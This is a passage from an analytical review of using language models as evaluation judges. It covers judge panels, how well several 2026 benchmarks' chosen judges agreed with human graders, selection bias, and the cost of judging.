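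Simpler ways to increase variety did little. Panels of nine with at most one judge from each developer were only slightly more diverse than random panels, and no more diverse on MNLI-m. Reordering the answer options changed some of a judge's labels but didn't make it act as a new, independent judge. In 86 of 91 cases, the judge's errors after reordering were more correlated with the other judges' errors than they would have been if the same share of its labels had changed at random.

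### Replacing one large judge with several smaller ones

Li and colleagues didn't compare a panel of medium-sized judges with a single large one. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant came closer by combining the smaller model from each of their five families. This panel agreed with people 70 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for its best member and 71 percent for the best large judge. A panel of the larger models also reached 71 percent. Voting therefore brought the smaller judges roughly level with the large ones, though the best smaller judge was already only two points behind the best large one.

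They also built a panel of three that paired a judge that favoured the first reply with one that favoured the second. It was less easily swayed than the other panels, but apologies and the order of the replies still affected it. They had picked its members using results from the same data, so it might do worse on new material.

The evidence on panels is mixed for tasks with reference answers. In 2024, Verga and colleagues' panel of three cheaper models beat GPT-4, although one of its members did nearly as well alone. The best panel in SLMJury beat its best judge by only 0.06 points.

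Voting can also discard the findings of a judge that is better than the rest. DeShong and colleagues had five judges look for invented facts in 400 responses, 200 from each of two dental coaching models. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 121 responses, including 39 that none of the other four judges flagged. Those four included Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. A majority vote would have dismissed all 39. No expert had graded the responses, so GPT-6.1 Sol may have been raising false alarms or catching errors the others missed.

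Cost further weakens the case for a panel. At Anthropic's August 2026 prices, five Haiku 4.5 verdicts cost as much as one Opus 5 verdict of the same length. A panel of cheap judges is therefore worthwhile only if it is more accurate than one expensive judge, or if the evaluator can run them locally.

An evaluator can estimate how much a panel would help before paying for one, using the same human-labelled items that test each judge alone. If two judges are each wrong on 50 of 1,000 items and their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on only two or three. If they are both wrong on 30, a third judge can't outvote them on those items, and a different or larger judge is a better use of the money.

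## Judges chosen in published evaluations

Researchers who build a benchmark often need a judge, and some test several candidates against human labels before choosing one. These tests are less controlled than the experiments above because the candidates differ in developer, age and size all at once. However, they show how judges perform on the material the researchers need to grade, and why they chose a particular model.

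### Checking answers against a reference

The smallest judge chosen in these reports has 8 billion parameters. Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, studied whether models that listen to recordings invent answers to questions the recording leaves open. When a question did have an answer, a judge compared the model's reply with a gold answer and a transcript, then returned one word: correct, incorrect or abstained. The team graded 93 replies by hand and tried five models, two of them also with a step-by-step prompt:

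| Judge | Matches with hand grading (of 93) | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 89 | 1.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88 | 3.09 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 86 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86 | 1.89 |
| Qwen3-8B, step by step | 82 | 15.78 |
| Ministral-3-8B, step by step | 78 | 52.44 |

Qwen3-8B without step-by-step reasoning was chosen because it was the fastest, had open weights and came within one reply of the best score. Qwen3.6-27B took almost three times as long and was no more accurate. The top five scores are only three replies apart, so their order means little, but a large benefit from size would probably have shown up even in a sample this small.

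Step-by-step prompts reduced the two judges' matches by six and eight. Overthinking may not fully explain the drop, since the paper also reports that nearly a fifth of replies with step-by-step reasoning had no readable verdict. Small changes to the prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model. Telling the judge not to reward long answers lowered agreement from 92 to 89 percent, and removing the transcript lowered it from 94 to 90.

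Nesterenko and colleagues then inspected the cases where the judge and the hand grading differed, and found two errors. One gold answer listed only one of the two properties named in the recording, so replies that gave both were marked wrong. The hand grading had also rejected a reply that matched the gold answer word for word. Fixing both errors raised the judge's score from 87 matches to 88. Checking only the disagreements can never lower a judge's score, because it misses items that the judge and the label both got wrong.

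Because of a programming mistake, the software called the judge only for questions whose answers had to be inferred, and the main test set had none. A program that compared text strings therefore graded the whole set, and it marked "oxygen therapy" wrong because the gold answer was "oxygen supplementation". Fixing the mistake raised the tested systems' accuracy by up to 30 points, far more than any choice among the five judges could have. The 93 hand-graded replies also came from the inferred questions, which were about synthesised speech, while the judge was mainly meant to grade replies to questions whose answers were stated outright in human recordings. Those replies are probably easier to check, but the team didn't measure agreement on them.

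*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sample but compared only one judge with people. The benchmark tests how well AI systems remember long records of an agent's work. The judge, Qwen3-32B, reads a question, a reference answer and a system's answer, and returns yes or no without an explanation. At least two annotators labelled each of 300 answers from GPT-5.2, 50 from each of six kinds of task. Qwen3-32B matched their labels on 278 answers, or 92.67 percent. It passed 7 answers that the annotators had marked wrong and failed 15 that they had marked right.

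Those counts give a kappa of 0.83 and a macro-F1 of 0.92, so the high agreement doesn't come from one label being much more common. The two kinds of error also partly cancel. The judge would give GPT-5.2 a score of 65.7 percent on these items, compared with 68.3 percent from people.

Zhao and colleagues also ran four other judges, but compared them with Qwen3-32B instead of the human labels. GPT-5.4 agreed with Qwen3-32B on 92.8 percent of items, GPT-5.2 on 91.8, a Claude 4.6 model on 88.8 and DeepSeek-v3.2 on 84.7. Because there are only two verdicts, one judge must be wrong whenever two disagree. DeepSeek-v3.2 differed from Qwen3-32B on 46 items. Qwen3-32B was wrong on at most 22 of those, so DeepSeek-v3.2, a much larger model, was wrong on at least 24 and did slightly worse on this sample.

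The same reasoning can't settle the comparison with GPT-5.4, whose accuracy could be anywhere from about 85 to 100 percent. A larger judge might have been clearly better, and the team could have checked this with the human labels it already had.

The human check also can't show whether the judge favours its own answers, because people labelled only answers from GPT-5.2, while most of the memory systems in the benchmark used Qwen3-32B to write theirs. Favouritism would probably raise the scores of all the systems built on Qwen3-32B by similar amounts, so it matters more when comparing them with other models than when ranking them against each other.

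### GPT-5 mini and its successor

In *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a cheap judge beat a newer model from the same developer and tier. The benchmark simulates conversations in which people from East and Southeast Asia ask an assistant for practical help, such as arranging a wedding tea ceremony in a hotel. The judge receives a list of goals and taboos hidden from the assistant, and rates six qualities from 1 to 5, including helpfulness, honesty and how plausible the scenario is. The judging is mostly open-ended, despite the detailed instructions.

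Three people rated each of 1,250 dialogues, from a pool of 42 annotators matched to the region and language. The researchers compared 11 judges with the average human rating. These are some of the results, where a negative bias means that the judge gave lower ratings than people:

| Judge | Average error (points) | Within one point of people (%) | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.581 | 90.1 | −0.126 |
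| Qwen 3.6 Flash | 0.682 | 83.0 | −0.025 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.703 | 81.1 | −0.224 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.932 | 67.7 | −0.550 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.959 | 65.6 | −0.757 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.081 | 58.8 | −0.995 |
| Grok 4.20 | 1.312 | 45.0 | −1.095 |
| Best panel of three | 0.540 | 86.4 | −0.125 |

Tan and colleagues chose GPT-5 mini as their only judge. The best of 165 possible judge panels had a slightly smaller average error, but its scores were within one point of human scores less often, and it cost more.

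GPT-5.4 mini's poor result seems to come largely from harsh scoring. It rated dialogues 0.757 points lower than people did on average, which accounts for most of its average error of 0.959. The prompts may be partly responsible, because they tell the judge to be strict and, for plausibility, to give a 4 or 5 in no more than about a quarter of cases. Scores that followed the suggested distribution for plausibility would average about 2.7. GPT-5 mini, the judge closest to people, averaged 3.31 for plausibility across the benchmark, so it didn't follow this instruction closely. If newer models follow such instructions more literally, they would look worse here without being worse at telling good dialogues from bad ones. The researchers didn't test this, but they could easily check it by adding a constant to GPT-5.4 mini's scores.

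GPT-5 mini also appears to beat people, who came within one point of each other 87.5 percent of the time and differed by 0.727 points on average. But the comparison favours the judge, as it did in JHealthBench-L, because the researchers compared people with one another but compared the judge with the average of three people. If people's errors are independent, similar in size and roughly bell-shaped, a fourth person's average distance from the average of three would be about

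$$0.727 \times \sqrt{\frac{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}}{1 + 1}} \approx 0.59$$

GPT-5 mini's error was 0.581, so it was about as close to the consensus as another annotator would have been, a good result for a cheap model.

Coming within one point of the human average is easy on a five-point scale. A judge that gave every dialogue a 4 would succeed whenever that average was between 3 and 5. It might have scored well here without distinguishing between dialogues, since GPT-5 mini's ratings of similar dialogues averaged 4.41 for the quality of the help and 3.79 for realism, and people gave slightly higher ratings. None of the three measures in the table corrects for chance, so they are better evidence of whether a judge's scores are at the right level than of whether it can rank dialogues.

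The study is also weak evidence about size, because most of the 11 candidates came from cheap tiers and none was the full GPT-5.4 or a Claude model. GPT-5 mini simulated the user, judged the dialogues and was also one of the 18 assistants being evaluated, among which it ranked first. The dialogues that people rated seem to have come from GPT-5 mini as well, so the human check couldn't show whether the model favours its own style over other assistants'.

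### Five judges of robot safety

In *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the cheapest candidate judges did clearly worse, even with a reference answer. The paper tested whether AI models that could control robots recognise hazards, such as handing someone a knife blade first. The tested model chooses a type of response, such as refusing or asking a question, then names the risk and proposes the next action. A program checks the type of response. If the type is right, the judge uses the images and the reference answer to check the risk, the action and any question or safety constraints. A response passes only if it passes every check.

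Two experts labelled 400 responses independently and agreed on 99 percent of them before settling the rest. The judges did less well:

| Judge | Agreement, single images (%) | Agreement, image sequences (%) | Errors on all 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.7 | 93.0 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.3 | 91.0 | 35 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 90.3 | 90.0 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 87.0 | 51 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.3 | 85.0 | 59 |

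Cui and colleagues chose GPT-5 as their judge. Its lead over Qwen3.8-Flash is too large to attribute to chance. Its nine-item lead over Claude Sonnet 5 could be chance or a real difference, depending on how many errors the two judges share, which the paper doesn't report. The ranking doesn't simply follow size or age. GPT-5 was older than Claude Sonnet 5, and the researchers didn't test the largest current models as judges.

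The judges differ less on individual checks than on the final verdict. On single images, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini-3.7-Flash all had a kappa of 0.968 when judging whether a clarifying question was about the right thing. Qwen3.8-Flash had kappas between 0.79 and 0.85 on the four checks, but only 0.71 on the final verdict. Because one mistaken check can make the whole verdict wrong, an evaluator who has to use a weaker judge may learn more from reporting each check separately than from a single pass rate.

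The choice of judge had little effect on the benchmark's results. When the researchers rescored five models using Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini-3.7-Flash as judges, no score moved by more than 1.5 points. Claude Sonnet 5 produced the same ranking, and Gemini-3.7-Flash reordered only three models, whose single-image scores were within 1.9 points of each other.

The error rates help explain this stability. Among the 300 labelled responses to single images, GPT-5 passed about 7 bad ones and failed 12 good ones, while Gemini-3.7-Flash passed 12 bad ones and failed 17 good ones. Each judge therefore counted about five too few passes, even though Gemini-3.7-Flash made about ten more errors. The program's check of the response type, which is the same for every judge, also determines much of the score. Gemini-3.7-Flash would have been good enough to compare models on this benchmark, but GPT-5 is safer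 for deciding whether a particular response is acceptable. The researchers didn't rescore the models with the two weakest judges.

### A judge that has to use a browser

In *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026), the cheapest judge was too inaccurate for its low price to matter much. In this benchmark, models build a complete web application from a written description. A judge then opens the application in a browser, follows a workflow of about 11 steps, such as creating an account and publishing a post, and marks each step as passed or failed. An application's score is the share of its workflows in which at least 90 percent of the steps pass.

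To choose a judge, the researchers took 18 applications with 1,401 steps in total. Two of three human reviewers tested each application by hand. This is how often each judge agreed with the reviewers, averaged over the three:

| Judge | Agreement with people (%) | Cost per workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4 | not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.3 | $1.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | not stated |
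| GPT-5.2 | 36.1 | $0.093 |

The reviewers agreed with each other 88.6 to 93.6 percent of the time. Tran and colleagues prioritized agreement over cost and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it was effectively tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

GPT-5.2's result is strange because reversing all its pass-or-fail verdicts would have raised its agreement to about 64 percent. It built working applications almost as well as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the same study, so it wasn't generally weak. It probably had trouble operating the browser and marked steps as failed when it couldn't complete them. If it gave up early, that would also help explain its low cost. The paper doesn't explain the result, so the result is a poor basis for conclusions about cheap judges in general. The study tested no small models as judges.

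The researchers measured human agreement only for steps, which is also an incomplete guide to the benchmark's published scores because each workflow depends on many steps. A workflow with 11 steps can pass with one failed step but not with two. If a judge wrongly failed 7 percent of good steps at random, it would fail about 18 percent of the 11-step workflows that worked perfectly.

In a test of repeatability at the level of applications, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the same 18 applications five times. The standard error of the scores was 1.0 to 3.0 points, depending on which model had built the applications. Scores changed more when a model built the applications again than when Claude Sonnet 4.5 regraded the same ones.

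### What a judge costs

At Anthropic's August 2026 list prices, a Haiku 4.5 verdict that reads 400 tokens and writes 5 costs

$$\frac{400 \times \$1 + 5 \times \$5}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$0.000425$$

The table applies the same price list to every verdict in two of the benchmarks above. AMA-Bench's main comparisons cover 24 models and memory systems, with 2,496 questions each. CultureConverse has 18 assistants, with 14,610 dialogues each and six ratings per dialogue. The token counts are assumptions based on the kind of prompt and reply each benchmark uses.

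| Job | Verdicts | Tokens read and written | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdicts on short answers | 59,904 | 400 and 5 | $25 | $51 | $127 |
| Six ratings with short explanations | 1,577,880 | 3,000 and 200 | $6,312 | $12,623 | $31,558 |

On the first job, moving from the cheapest judge to Opus 5 adds about $100. Human labels can cost more than that. If two people each spend two minutes on each of 300 answers, the work takes 20 hours. At the 20 Singapore dollars an hour that Tan and colleagues paid annotators in Singapore, that comes to 400 Singapore dollars, more than it would cost to grade the whole benchmark with Opus 5. Price is therefore a weak reason to use a small judge for short verdicts on a benchmark of this size, and an even weaker reason to leave large models out of the comparison. On the second job, the difference is about $25,000, so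 it is worth looking for a cheaper judge that agrees equally well with people.

A judge that operates software is expensive because it has to read the screen again and again, even though it writes little at each step. Vibe Code Bench has 473 workflows in its test set, so grading all 16 models once takes 7,568 runs. That would cost about $11,200 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $700 with GPT-5.2. Grading one application with Claude Sonnet 4.6 would cost about $14 on average, more than the $11.91 it cost to build one with GPT-5.3-Codex, the best model.

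For an evaluator who runs open models on existing hardware, the main resource a judge uses is time. In the speech study, the main test set had 141 questions with answers, and two systems answered each under two prompts, so the judge had at most 564 replies to grade. At the measured speeds, Qwen3-8B would grade them in about 10 minutes and Qwen3.6-27B in about 29. With the step-by-step prompt, Qwen3-8B would need two and a half hours. Using the smaller model saves 19 minutes, which hardly matters on a job this small, but it would save almost two days on a job 150 times as large.

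### What these reports leave out

Of the four studies that compared several candidate judges, only CultureConverse found a lead for the best judge over the runner-up that was clearly larger than chance would produce. The top judges were practically tied in the speech study and Vibe Code Bench, and the lead in EmbodiSafety is uncertain. The 1,401 steps in Vibe Code Bench come from only 18 applications, so they are weaker evidence than 1,401 independent steps would be.

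The four studies also scored the winning judge on the same items they used to choose it, which tends to overstate its accuracy. None reports the winner's agreement with people on new items. The bias is probably small with four or five candidates, and larger for the best of 165 panels. AMA-Bench avoids this bias because it compared only one judge with human labels, but for the same reason it gives no direct evidence that Qwen3-32B was the right choice. JHealthBench-L used a more careful procedure, fixing its selection rules before comparing any judges.

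Another weakness is that the labelled sample often differs from the material the judge goes on to grade. AMA-Bench drew its sample from one model's answers, and CultureConverse seems to have done the same. The speech study drew its sample from a different kind of question. EmbodiSafety did better by sampling responses from every model it tested. A judge that is accurate on one system's answers may be too strict or too lenient with another's, which could distort a ranking of the systems.

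Published reports probably also make judges look better than they are. A team whose first judge disagrees with people can change the model or the prompt until the agreement looks acceptable, then describe only the final version. If no judge works, the team may return to human grading and never report the failure. Nesterenko and colleagues are unusually open about their failures, listing three attempted improvements that failed and the mistake that kept their judge from running. Readers of other papers can rarely tell how many prompts or models the team tried before one worked.
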